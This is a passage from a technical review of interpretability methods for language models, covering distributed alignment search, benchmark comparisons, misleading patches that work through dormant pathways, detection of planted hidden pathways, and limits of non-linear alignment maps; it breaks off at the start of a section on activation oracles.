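Other methods choose a direction from the activations alone. The difference of means, which beat SAE features in AxBench, and the linear probe need labels, such as singular and plural. Principal component analysis (PCA) and SAEs don't need labels. PCA finds the directions along which activations vary most.

A probe and DAS both use labels to learn a direction. The probe's loss falls when the direction separates singular from plural activations, even if the model never uses it, while the DAS loss falls only when a patch changes the output. DAS is therefore better suited to finding causes, but it trains on nearly the same quantity that benchmarks use to score it.

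### How the benchmarks rank them

CausalGym (Aryaman Arora, Dan Jurafsky and Christopher Potts, 2024) compares seven methods on 29 grammatical tasks in Pythia models of nine sizes. It scores each method by how far a patch moves the log odds of the source's answer over the base's answer. It takes the method's score at the best token region in each layer and averages these scores over layers, and DAS scored highest. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) divides the published scores by the score of whole-state patching, which CausalGym reports as a baseline. The table gives the median over tasks.

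| Method | Pythia-70m | Pythia-1b | Pythia-6.9b |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 3.08 | 2.38 | 2.47 |
| Linear probe | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Difference of means | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| PCA | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Some of the differences among the methods ranked below DAS come from a bug in the benchmark's code. It swaps the token positions of the base and source, so on 19 of the tasks it can patch the wrong token. Tanyel and Ayvaz corrected this in five small Pythia models. On those tasks, the difference of means rose from 58–78% of the whole-state score to 96–98%, and the probes reached 96–100%, though DAS still came first on all 19.

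RAVEL, by Jing Huang and colleagues (2024), adds a test of specificity. Suppose a researcher patches the direction for a city's country from a source prompt about Tokyo into a base prompt about Paris. The model should now place Paris in Japan, but still answer "Europe" if the prompt asks for the continent. A method scores well only if it changes the chosen attribute and leaves the others alone. Whole-state patching copies every attribute, so it should fail whenever the answer ought to stay the same.

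*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a broader benchmark that includes part of RAVEL and has two tracks. The track for causal variables measures interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). In one task, the variable is the carried 1 in an addition. If the base input is 17 + 25, which carries a 1, and the source is 30 + 47, which doesn't, patching the right features should change the answer from 42 to 32.

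The table shows IIA in percent, averaged over layers, from the benchmark results that Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) compiled in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. "Answer position" is the place of the correct option in a multiple-choice question.

| Features patched | City's country (Llama-3.1 8B) | Answer position (Llama-3.1 8B) | Carried 1 (Llama-3.1 8B) | Carried 1 (Gemma-2 2B) |
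|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS subspace | 58 | 77 | 54 | 31 |
| Neurons | 53 | 66 | 47 | 33 |
| SAE features | 50 | 58 | 38 | 32 |
| Principal components | 48 | 53 | 37 | 32 |
| Whole state | 47 | 46 | 35 | 29 |

DAS did best overall, though not on addition in Gemma. SAE features did no better than neurons. Mueller and colleagues trained a mask to select the neurons, principal components or SAE features whose patches best matched the causal model. They didn't use the features' descriptions, so bad labels can't explain the SAE result, though they might in AxBench. The comparison still favours DAS, because it could learn new directions while the masks could only select existing ones.

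Two newer methods that extend DAS with non-linear functions scored higher than DAS, and both reached 70% on the country task in Llama. Arad and colleagues want more controls before crediting the gain to the subject model, because a flexible method might learn the variable on its own.

MIB's other track ranks methods for finding circuits. It measures faithfulness at many circuit sizes and summarises the resulting curve with two areas. The area under the curve is higher for methods that select components that help performance, and the area between the curve and 1 measures how far the circuits' behaviour is from the full model's. For indirect object identification in GPT-2, the second area is 0.75 for random circuits and 0.02 to 0.03 for the best methods. The most reliable method was attribution patching on the connections between components, with gradients averaged over several steps between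 the two inputs.

Patching each connection exactly was sometimes much worse. On the same task in Qwen-2.5, it had a distance of 0.49, compared with 0.02 for the gradient method. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this is because the slower method used fewer examples, and because testing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. In the 2025 shared task, teams improved on the earlier results by averaging several methods' scores and by dropping connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples. The best method depended on which of the two areas was used as the score.

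### When a part does more than the whole

In the CausalGym benchmark, a successful patch makes the model behave as if it had received the source input. Patching a single learned direction moves the output two to three times as far as patching the whole state, which is puzzling because whole-state patching copies everything the source run computed at the site.

The explanation starts with one pair of inputs. Let z be the log odds of the source's answer over the base's, let Δ = h_s − h_b be the difference between the activations, and let w be the gradient of z at the site. To first order, the same approximation as in attribution patching, changing the activation by v changes z by w·v. A patch along a unit direction d changes the activation by (d·Δ)d, so its effect is

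e(d) = (w·d)(d·Δ)

Now split the activation space into directions d₁, d₂, …, dₙ at right angles to each other. The changes along them add up to Δ, and therefore

e(d₁) + e(d₂) + … + e(dₙ) = w·Δ

The right-hand side is the effect of patching the whole state. The effect of patching one part can exceed it only if the other parts together have a negative effect, meaning they push the output back towards the base's answer.

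Take a gradient of (3, −2) and a difference of (1, 1). The whole state moves the output by 3 − 2 = 1.

| Patch | Direction | Change in activation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state | – | (1, 1) | 1 |
| First axis | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 3 |
| Second axis | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | −2 |
| Along Δ | (0.71, 0.71) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Best single direction | (0.995, 0.099) | (1.09, 0.11) | 3.05 |
| At right angles to the best | (−0.099, 0.995) | (−0.09, 0.89) | −2.05 |

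The best direction lies halfway between w and Δ. If d makes an angle a with w and b with Δ, its effect is |w||Δ| cos a cos b, which is largest when the two angles are equal. The maximum is

½(w·Δ + |w||Δ|) = ½(1 + √26) ≈ 3.05

This patch makes nearly all the change that favours the source's answer and omits most of the change that opposes it. It moves the first coordinate slightly beyond its value in the source run. The calculation does not use the concept that the direction is supposed to represent.

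The omitted change could still be a separate feature that happens to differ between the inputs, in which case leaving it out would correctly isolate number. This is possible with CausalGym's agreement pairs because they change the noun as well as its number, for example from "minister" to "senators". Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore built pairs that differ only in number. At the last layer, DAS still had 1.20 to 2.14 times the effect of whole-state patching, depending on the model, compared with 1.17 to 2.09 times on the original pairs. Changing only the noun had no effect on average. This is strong evidence that the noun doesn't explain the result, though such pairs can't separate number from other properties of the plural form.

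When the same direction is used for many pairs, its largest possible average effect is the largest eigenvalue of the average of ½(wΔᵀ + Δwᵀ) over the pairs. The average effect of patching the whole state is the sum of all that matrix's eigenvalues. Researchers can calculate both before any training.

### Changing only the objective

Training DAS with cross-entropy favours this maximum, even when the patch overshoots the probability that the model gives on the source sentence. For example, if the model gives "is" a probability of 80% when it reads the source sentence, a patch that reproduces this has a loss of 0.22, while a patch that raises the probability to 99% has a loss of 0.01.

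Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this first at the readout, the last layer's activation at the last token. The model's next prediction depends only on the readout, so patching the whole state there has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. They call this effect T. They trained single directions in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, using the same random starting directions and changing only the loss. With cross-entropy, the effect of DAS exceeded T in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and the median effect in each model was between 1.64 T and 3.00 T. With a squared error that penalised any departure from T, the median distance from T was 3%.

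The first-order formula also predicted how large the excess could get. On tasks with two possible answers, the median angle between the gradient and the average change in activation was 79.7°, close to the 78.7° in the worked example. At 79.7°, patching the best direction has about 3.3 times the effect of patching the whole state. Using the measured angle, the formula predicted the maximum with a median error of 2.1% to 5.6%, depending on the model, excluding Gemma-2-9B.

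Inside the network, one site usually carries only part of T, so the effect of whole-state patching, G, has to be measured at each site. In six small models, the effect of DAS trained with cross-entropy significantly exceeded G at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. Using T as the target for the squared error hardly helped, because the patch was then trained to produce the whole effect even at a site that contributes a tenth of it. Using G as the target brought the learned effects close to G.

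A loss that targets G should give a result near G, so this result mainly confirms that the objective controls the size of the effect. A comparison without training is more informative. Outside indirect object identification, where the difference of means doesn't track the answer, patching along the difference of means produced 88% of the summed effect of whole-state patching, patching along the average gradient produced 93%, and patching along the direction halfway between them produced 211%. The excess over whole-state patching therefore comes from the choice of direction, and training with cross-entropy is one way to find a direction that produces it.

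Much of the excess inside the network involves attention. A patch can make later heads attend more to the patched token, even when copying the whole state would not. When Tanyel and Ayvaz fixed all later attention patterns at their base-run values, 58% of the summed excess disappeared, but whole-state patching kept 90% of its effect.

### A check for learned effects

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose comparing every learned effect with whole-state patching at the same site, in three steps.

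1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching, with a confidence interval. Since a site may matter only in combination with another, also patch it together with one other part of the sentence in the same layer and calculate how much the site adds. Use the setting that gives the larger effect on the training pairs.
2. Report the learned effect divided by this reference. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective selected, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
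3. If the reference is not clearly above zero but the learned effect is, don't conclude that the network uses the site.

They also recommend repeating the learned patch with attention frozen. The whole check takes at most five patched runs per test pair, and they released a library, OwnEffect, to run it.

One example is a film review, "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is", which Qwen2.5-0.5B should continue with "great". The source input is a negative review, and the effects are multiples of T.

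| Site | DAS | Whole state | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.102 | 8.5 |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | about 0 | – |

Patching the whole state has about five times as much effect at "sweet" in layer 2 as at "cherished" in layer 10, but "cherished" looks much more important when judged by DAS alone. Freezing attention lowers the DAS effect at "cherished" from 0.86 to 0.09, which is about the effect of patching the whole state there.

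### What happens to the rankings

DAS ranked first in CausalGym. Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the benchmark's maps in six models and found that this lead came entirely from DAS's excess over whole-state patching at the same places, not from finding better places to patch. Whole-state patching did about as well at the places DAS preferred as at its own best places. CausalGym had already suggested that much of DAS's high score came from access to the model's outputs, and it also reported a score that subtracts performance on a control task with arbitrary labels. On that measure, DAS beat whole-state patching on the median task only in the two smallest of the nine models.

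The maps DAS produces mostly match those from whole-state patching. CausalGym used DAS to trace how Pythia-1b handles "No farmer that contacted no guard has caught any", where the first "No" makes "any" possible. Both methods show the information moving from "No" to "that", then to "has", and finally to the main verb. But DAS also has an effect of 1.1 T to 1.4 T at "No" from layer 6 to layer 8, where whole-state patching gives at most 0.06 T. Someone who saw only the DAS map could conclude that "No" still matters in those layers.

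Another published result turned out to be uncertain rather than inflated. Curt Tigges and colleagues reported that a single sentiment direction recovered 109.8% of the change in Pythia-1.4b, at a site where patching the whole state recovers exactly 100%. A rerun of their code gave 114.7%, with an interval from 85.0% to 137.4%. None of the seven models tested had an interval entirely above 100%.

Benchmarks that score accuracy are harder to judge. IIA measures how often the patched model prefers the right answer, regardless of the margin, so an excess doesn't show up when whole-state patching already gets every pair right. When whole-state patching gets some pairs wrong, an inflated direction can make the model prefer the right answer on those pairs. At roughly half of the internal sites where DAS had an excess, it was also significantly more accurate than whole-state patching.

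DAS's lead in MIB isn't necessarily due to inflation. On the RAVEL pairs, whole-state patching should fail because it changes attributes that should stay the same, so a method that beats it there has separated one attribute from the others to some extent. CausalGym has no such pairs, so a larger effect there isn't evidence of a cleaner direction. The newer methods that outscore DAS on MIB may isolate variables better, or they may only produce stronger effects, and we can't tell which from accuracy alone.

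### Where the first-order analysis stops

The calculation assumes a constant gradient, which works well at the readout. The median error in the predicted effect of whole-state patching there ranged from 0.05% to 3.8% across 13 models. The exception was Gemma-2-9B, which caps the size of its final logits. In that model, the best direction exceeded the predicted maximum in 47 of 71 tasks, and in none when Tanyel and Ayvaz removed the cap.

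The prediction is much weaker inside the network. At 4,894 sites, at least one DAS run exceeded the first-order maximum, mostly through attention. The predicted excess ranked the sites only moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.62. The reporting check doesn't depend on this theory, because it compares two measured effects.

Patching part of a state doesn't always have a larger effect than patching the whole state. In indirect object identification with twenty names, different pairs need different directions, and no single direction reached T in any model. With 16 or more dimensions, DAS exceeded T in every case. The sum rule also requires parts at right angles to each other, so it doesn't cover SAE features or non-linear methods, although whole-state patching can still serve as their reference. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested only patching, and only in base models without instruction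 tuning, and their numbers don't apply to steering or ablation.

The reference can be too low because it combines a site with at most one other part of the sentence and therefore misses effects that need three or more parts together. It also doesn't show whether a direction is the right one. In the worked example, a patch along Δ changes the activation by (1, 1), and a patch along w changes it by (0.23, −0.15). Both have an effect of exactly 1, the same as patching the whole state, although the two directions are nearly at right angles.

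## Interventions that succeed through the wrong pathway

A patch can have exactly the predicted effect and still mislead if it works through a part of the network that does nothing in ordinary runs. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example small enough to check by hand.

### A network with three hidden units

The network takes a number x and computes three hidden values: h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x. Its output is 2h₂ + h₃, which always equals x. The output does not depend on h₁. Changing h₂ would change the output, but h₂ is zero on every input. Only h₃ carries x from the input to the output.

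Let the base input be x = 1 and the source input x = −1. A patch that transfers x should change the output from 1 to −1.

| Direction patched | New (h₁, h₂, h₃) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (0, −1, 1) | −1 |
| (1, −1, 0)/√2 | (0, 1, 1) | 3 |

Patching along h₃ changes the output to −1, as it should. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives the same output without changing h₃. The projection on this direction is 1/√2 on the base input and −1/√2 on the source, so the patch subtracts 1 from both h₁ and h₂. The change in h₁ has no effect on the output, but h₂ falls to −1, a value it never takes on these inputs without patching, and the output becomes 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1.

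Patching along a direction changes the model's output only if the activation's projection onto that direction differs between the two inputs and the output depends on that projection. Makelov and colleagues call a direction causally disconnected if its projection differs between the inputs but doesn't affect the output, and dormant if its projection can affect the output but is the same for both inputs. The direction halfway between two such directions meets both conditions. Its projection differs because of the disconnected direction, and patching it changes the output because it also moves the activation along the dormant one.

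Comparing the patch with whole-state patching, as the last section recommended, wouldn't reveal the problem here, because both change the output from 1 to −1. But the last row of the table hints at it, since patching along the third direction moves the output the wrong way by 2, exactly canceling the effect of the misleading patch.

### Name position in GPT-2

The same thing can happen in a real model. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, GPT-2 small has to predict the name that isn't repeated. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal into the residual stream indicating whether the repeated name came first or second. The name mover heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 sits between the two groups, but earlier work found that it contributes little to the task.

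Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a single direction that carries the position signal, first among this MLP's 3,072 hidden neurons and then in the residual stream just after it. They measured how much a patch reduced the logit difference between the two names, as a percentage of its normal value. A 100% reduction makes the two names equally likely on average.

The hidden neurons affect the rest of the model only through an output matrix, which turns their 3,072 values into 768. The matrix's null space, the set of changes to those values that it turns into zero, therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions. If the model uses a direction, removing the direction's null-space part should make little difference to the patch's effect.

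| Patch | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| DAS direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| DAS direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Null-space part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

Patching the whole MLP made the model slightly more confident in the right name, while patching one direction inside it removed nearly half of the logit difference. Most of that effect disappeared without the null-space part. The residual-stream direction lost little in the same test. (No part of the residual stream is ignored by every later component, so here the "null space" is the part that the three main name movers ignore.)

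Two further checks support the same conclusion. The residual-stream direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 expected for random directions. For the MLP, Makelov and colleagues replaced the weights with random numbers and still found a direction, and its effect was even stronger. Such a direction can hardly depend on anything the MLP has learned. Overfitting doesn't explain the result, because they tested on new names, objects and sentence templates.

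"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" predicts such directions in any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The MLP's input contains the signal, so its hidden activations will usually differ between inputs with different values of the signal, including in the null space of its output matrix. That matrix can also write in almost any direction, including the one that later components read. DAS only has to combine the null-space difference with a hidden direction that writes to those components.

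This problem also affects research on editing facts. In GPT-2 XL, patching along directions that DAS found in MLPs made the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", though patching the whole MLP had almost no effect. ROME, a popular editing method, makes a small change to one MLP's output matrix, and it works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35, an intervention on one direction closely reproduces ROME's edit, and that this intervention depends almost entirely on the direction's null-space part. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the edited layer stores the fact.

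### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, accept in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that such directions exist but object to calling them illusions.

Their main argument is that the null-space test also rejects the correct direction. In the three-unit network, h₃ is the one unit that carries the signal, and its direction is (0, 0, 1). This splits into a null-space part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the remainder alone keeps only 20% of the effect, moving the output from 1 to 0.6 instead of −1, so the test would classify h₃ as an illusion.

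The correct direction keeps only 20% of its effect because its remainder is left at its reduced length of 0.45. If we rescale the remainder to length 1, as an ordinary patch requires, it produces the full effect. (According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling should widen the gap, but in this network rescaling closes it.) The misleading direction also passes after rescaling, because the output depends on only one direction, (0, 2, 1), and the remainder of any direction points along it. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the correct one. The test therefore can't separate the two in this network with or without rescaling, though it may do better in a real MLP with 768 outputs.

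Wu and colleagues argue more generally that a genuine representation will usually have a component in the next layer's null space, because the directions along which activations vary on real inputs need not be orthogonal to the directions that layer ignores. They call this "a simple fact about the geometry of representations". They also point out that the network in the example can be described as computing x − x + x, where (1, 1, 0)/√2 carries one copy of the input, h₃ carries another, and the third direction cancels one of them.

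Makelov and colleagues anticipated this. They concede that the labels in the small network depend on the choice of coordinates, and that the MLP in GPT-2 might contain two subspaces that carry the position signal and cancel each other out. They think this is unlikely because the effect survives random weights and strong features rarely cancel so exactly. Such cancellation would also mean that every MLP between two communicating components takes part in the task, whereas the circuits researchers have found tend to be sparse. Their argument assumes that attention heads and MLPs are the right units of explanation. If we treated the MLP and the heads before it as one unit, there would be much less reason to call the direction an illusion.

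The reply also criticises the experiments. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. They correctly note that the logit difference can fall by 50% when the probability of the right name drops only from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2 normally favours the right name by about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% reduction in the logit difference brings this down to about 6 to 1. Several components share the signal, so an effect of that size from one of them would matter if it were genuine.

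Their objection to the Eiffel Tower experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to produce the source's answer, and it would probably fail on any other fact.

When Wu and colleagues reran the name experiment, they got almost the same numbers. A DAS direction in the residual stream after layer 8 changed the answer in about 70% of cases, and one in the MLP changed it in 4%. The two groups therefore agree that this MLP carries little or no usable position information. Geiger, one of Wu's coauthors, also co-wrote the conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

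The reply is right that the null-space test fails as a general rule, but the evidence against the MLP direction doesn't depend on that test. Patching the whole MLP didn't move the output towards the source's answer, and a direction found in a random MLP worked just as well. Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS in the residual stream, where no earlier component can bypass the patch, and checking which components write to and read from the direction it finds.

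### Activations that the model never produces

In the three-unit network, the misleading patch set h₂ to a value outside its normal range. Patches often create activations that don't occur naturally, because they combine part of one activation with the rest of another. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* gives a geometric example. Suppose the natural activations fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. With enough patches, this happens for every shape except a box whose sides line up with the patched coordinates.

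In experiments with difference-of-means patching, SAE reconstructions and Boundless DAS, the altered activations were also further from the natural ones than two samples of natural activations were from each other.

A departure from natural activations can be harmless, for example if it lies entirely in the null space or if later layers use only the sign of a value and not its size. In other cases it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a unit or circuit that is inactive on natural inputs. The paper constructs a network in which one unit computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ and outputs zero if the result is negative. This unit outputs zero on all four natural activations, two for class A and two for class B. Adding the difference of means to the class B activation (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), on which the unit outputs 0.5. The network then outputs "class A", entirely because of a unit that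 is never active on natural class A activations. For the other class B activation, the same addition produces the same output through a unit that class A does use, so counting correct answers wouldn't distinguish the two cases.

A patch can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extension of the example, the patched network outputs "class A" as expected until a value from the context exceeds 0.75, then switches to a third class. Without the patch, that switch would require a value of 1.

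Whether this is a problem depends on the claim. Someone who wants to control a model may not care how the patch works, but a claim that the model uses a direction requires the patch to work through the model's ordinary pathway. One remedy is to add a term to the DAS loss that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended variable values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small weight on this term brought patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. A smaller distance lowers the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't rule them out, and the study left open how to tell harmful departures from harmless ones.

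### Planting pathways to get a ground truth

Detectors for hidden pathways are hard to evaluate because in a real model nobody knows which patches succeeded for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026) solved this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by adding hidden pathways to pretrained models.

Each planted unit measures the activity along some direction in a layer after the patched one, and stays at zero until that activity exceeds a threshold. Liu and Chen set the threshold above the highest value on any benchmark prompt, so the model behaves normally on all of these prompts. But an intervention that pushes the activity past the threshold can trigger the unit and change the answer. To test whether a successful patch depended on the planted units, Liu and Chen switch them off and repeat the patch. If the answer changes back, the patch succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

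The experiments covered GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 24 planted units at a time and 1,405,500 interventions in total. One task was subject-verb agreement, with prompts such as "The keys near the cabinet". The other was choosing "he" or "she" after prompts such as "The king from Paris said that". The interventions included whole-state patches, differences of means and several versions of DAS.

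The planted pathways came in four kinds. "Silent" pathways write directly to the output through new units. "Hijack" pathways drive one existing neuron, and "distributed" pathways drive 64. "In-range" pathways drive 128 neurons but keep each within its natural range, so only the combination of values is unusual.

### Distance from natural activations is a poor guide

In Liu and Chen's tests, the distance between a patched activation and natural ones did not reliably reveal when a patch had succeeded through the wrong mechanism. They scored distance measures by AUROC, which here measures how well they rank wrong-mechanism successes above genuine ones (chance is 0.5). On the pronoun task, the distance to the nearest natural activation and a related measure scored below chance in every model, between 0.21 and 0.46. Neither exceeded 0.62 on either task.

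Scores below 0.5 mean patches that succeeded through the wrong mechanism were usually closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change to the activations is enough to trigger a planted pathway, while altering the answer through the model's own mechanism often takes a larger one. Discarding the most unnatural patches could therefore raise the share of misleading ones among those that remain.

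### Clamping later neurons

Their alternative, called hidden-pathway contribution (HPC), looks at what happens after the patch. It first records the range of every later MLP neuron at the final token, separately for natural runs that give each answer. It then repeats the patched run while keeping each neuron within its range for the answer that the patch produced. The score is

HPC = (margin before clamping − margin after clamping) / typical natural margin

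where the margin is the logit difference in favour of the patched run's answer, and negative scores count as zero. Suppose that a patch makes the model favour "is" by 4, that clamping reduces this to 1, and that the typical natural margin is 3. The score is 1, so activity outside the natural ranges supplied as much of the decision as a whole ordinary margin.

HPC scored between 0.82 and 1.00 on silent, hijack and distributed pathways in all four models. Liu and Chen treat this as a sanity check because these pathways push individual units out of range, which is what clamping reverses. The table gives the AUROC on in-range pathways, which are the real test, for HPC and for a variant that first replaces each layer's activation with the closest match in a space fitted to 30 similar natural activations.

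| Model | Task | Distance at the patched site | Clamping | Closest match, then clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Pronouns | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 small | Agreement | 0.39 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Pronouns | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Agreement | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Pronouns | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Agreement | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
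| Qwen2.5-7B | Pronouns | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Agreement | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The variant helps considerably in the larger models, but no method was reliably better than chance on pronouns in Qwen. Liu and Chen regard in-range pathways as an unsolved problem.

### DAS finds the planted pathways

Distributed alignment search (DAS) often used a planted pathway when one was available. On the pronoun task, with the three easily detected kinds of planted pathway, the planted units supplied more than half of the margin in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes, depending on the model. On the agreement task, the share of such successes was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47% to 76% in Qwen. Liu and Chen attribute the low share in GPT-2 to a stronger natural signal for agreement.

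Another test used a restricted version of DAS that couldn't use the direction found in the unmodified model or the 32 directions along which activations varied most. Without access to most of the real signal, it should have failed. On pronouns in GPT-2, it still succeeded in 12% to 26% of cases, always relying mainly on the planted units. High interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is therefore weak evidence about a model's ordinary mechanism if an easier route to the same answer exists.

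In GPT-2, penalizing unnatural activations after the patch largely fixed the problem in ordinary DAS. The share of pronoun successes that relied mainly on the planted units fell from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty didn't fix restricted DAS, where at least 92% of the remaining successes still depended on those units. The penalty was not tested on the larger models.

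### How often it happens in unmodified models

A planted pathway shows that a patch can go wrong but doesn't measure how often this happens, so Liu and Chen applied HPC to the original models and counted successful patches with a score above 1. For ordinary patches, including DAS, the rate was at most 0.8% for every model and task. In Pythia-6.9B, restricted DAS succeeded in 24% to 33% of cases when they excluded only the original direction and the largest component, but none of its 2,232 successes scored above 1. The real signal probably extends beyond the directions they excluded.

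In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, about 30% of restricted DAS's successes on agreement scored above 1 (49 of 154 with one component excluded and 47 of 155 with four). All of these came from patches at the final token in layer 20 and involved neurons that are active in ordinary runs but that the patch had driven out of their usual range. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because, without a planted pathway, they can't confirm that the mechanism is wrong. Clamping can also distort the result if later layers compensate for it. The finding is a good reason to distrust restricted searches, but it doesn't show that 30% of patches in Qwen are misleading, since ordinary DAS at the same site had only 2 such cases in 808.

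The low rates elsewhere rule out only one kind of hidden pathway for most ordinary patches on these tasks. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when the pathway was visible in single neurons, but at most 2.6% when it was in-range. HPC also covers only MLP neurons at the final token, so it would miss a pathway through attention, where Tanyel and Ayvaz found much of DAS's excess effect.

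### When any algorithm fits any network

So far, the patches have changed a direction or a subspace. The theory of causal abstraction also allows patches that transform the activation with any invertible function (the alignment map), swap some of the resulting values between inputs, and transform back. This matters because a model might encode a variable along a curve, which no straight direction would capture.

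Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task. The theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
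4. The network has enough parts, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

These conditions aren't demanding. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, the second almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce all their outputs in practice.

The result makes sense if we think of the map as an enormous lookup table. Each activation identifies its input, so the map can compute the value of any variable the algorithm needs. After the swap, it can return an activation that makes the network output the algorithm's answer, essentially regardless of how the network itself computes answers.

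In the running example, one algorithm stores the subject's number and chooses the verb from it, while another stores the subject noun and looks up its number in the last step. With an unrestricted map, both could reach an IIA of 100% at the same site, so we couldn't use the score to determine which variable the model stores there.

Sutter and colleagues tested whether training can find the maps that the theorem proves exist, using Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their high-level algorithm for indirect object identification had one variable, the order of the names. With an eight-layer neural network as the map, interchange intervention accuracy was close to 100% even when the language model had random weights and couldn't do the task. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. On a simpler task about whether pairs of inputs are equal,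 the most complex maps reached over 80% on a network with random weights.

Powerful maps also hid differences between layers. On the equality task, linear maps had much lower IIA in the third layer than in the first, which suggests that the variables become harder to access there. The difference disappeared with non-linear maps.

Held-out data provides some protection, depending on how researchers split it. The maps did well on new test sentences, but in a separate IOI experiment they failed when the test names hadn't appeared in training. The equivalent precaution for agreement is to test on nouns that weren't in the training data. The non-linear methods that outscored DAS on the MIB benchmark need the same kind of check.

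### What a linearity assumption adds

Restricting the map to rotations, as the original DAS does, removes most of this freedom. A rotation can pick out a variable that already lies along some direction, but it can't compute a new one. In Pythia-410M, the IIA of linear maps roughly followed the model's ability as it learned the task, and came close to 100% only at the end of training. The IIA of the most complex maps was near 100% throughout training.

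This doesn't prove that the model's representations are linear. The result makes Sutter and colleagues lean towards that view, but they say they can't justify it formally. In some cases a linear map had a higher IIA than the model's accuracy, so the map may have learned part of the task itself. Linear maps can still have the problem described at the start of this section, since (1, 1, 0)/√2 is an ordinary direction.

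A linear map from a model's activations to the variables in a hypothesis may miss variables that the model encodes nonlinearly, but a more flexible map may appear to find variables that the model doesn't encode. Nobody has a principled rule for how much flexibility to allow. Researchers who train classifiers on activations have argued about the same trade-off for years without settling it.

The best justification for assuming linearity would come from the components that use the variable. Attention heads read the residual stream through matrix multiplication, after a rescaling step that changes little from one input to another. A head that responds to a variable therefore probably does so along particular directions. Researchers can compare these with the direction that DAS finds, as Makelov and colleagues did with the name movers. The argument is weaker for variables that MLPs read, because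 an MLP can combine several directions non-linearly.

For the running hypothesis, the relevant component is the head that carries the subject's number to the verb. If its weights respond strongly to d, and intervening on d also works for nouns outside the training set, a linear description of subject number is reasonable. Training the same map on a copy of the model with random weights would show how much of the IIA comes from the method alone.

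## Models trained to interpret arbitrary directions

The tests so far require someone to think of a hypothesis about a direction first. A reader model, a language model that takes vectors from the subject model as part of its input and writes text about them, can suggest one. Three kinds of reader model differ in what their training rewards, which determines what we can conclude from a good score.

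| Reader | Input | Training signal | Output | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | Activations and a question | Answers known from the text behind the activations | An answer | Comparison with a known answer, if there is one |
| Natural language autoencoder | One activation | How well a second model can rebuild the activation from the description | A description | Reconstruction error |
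| Maximally-activating example metamodel | Any direction | How closely the activations of the generated text align with the direction | Example text | One run of the text through the subject model |

### Activation oracles

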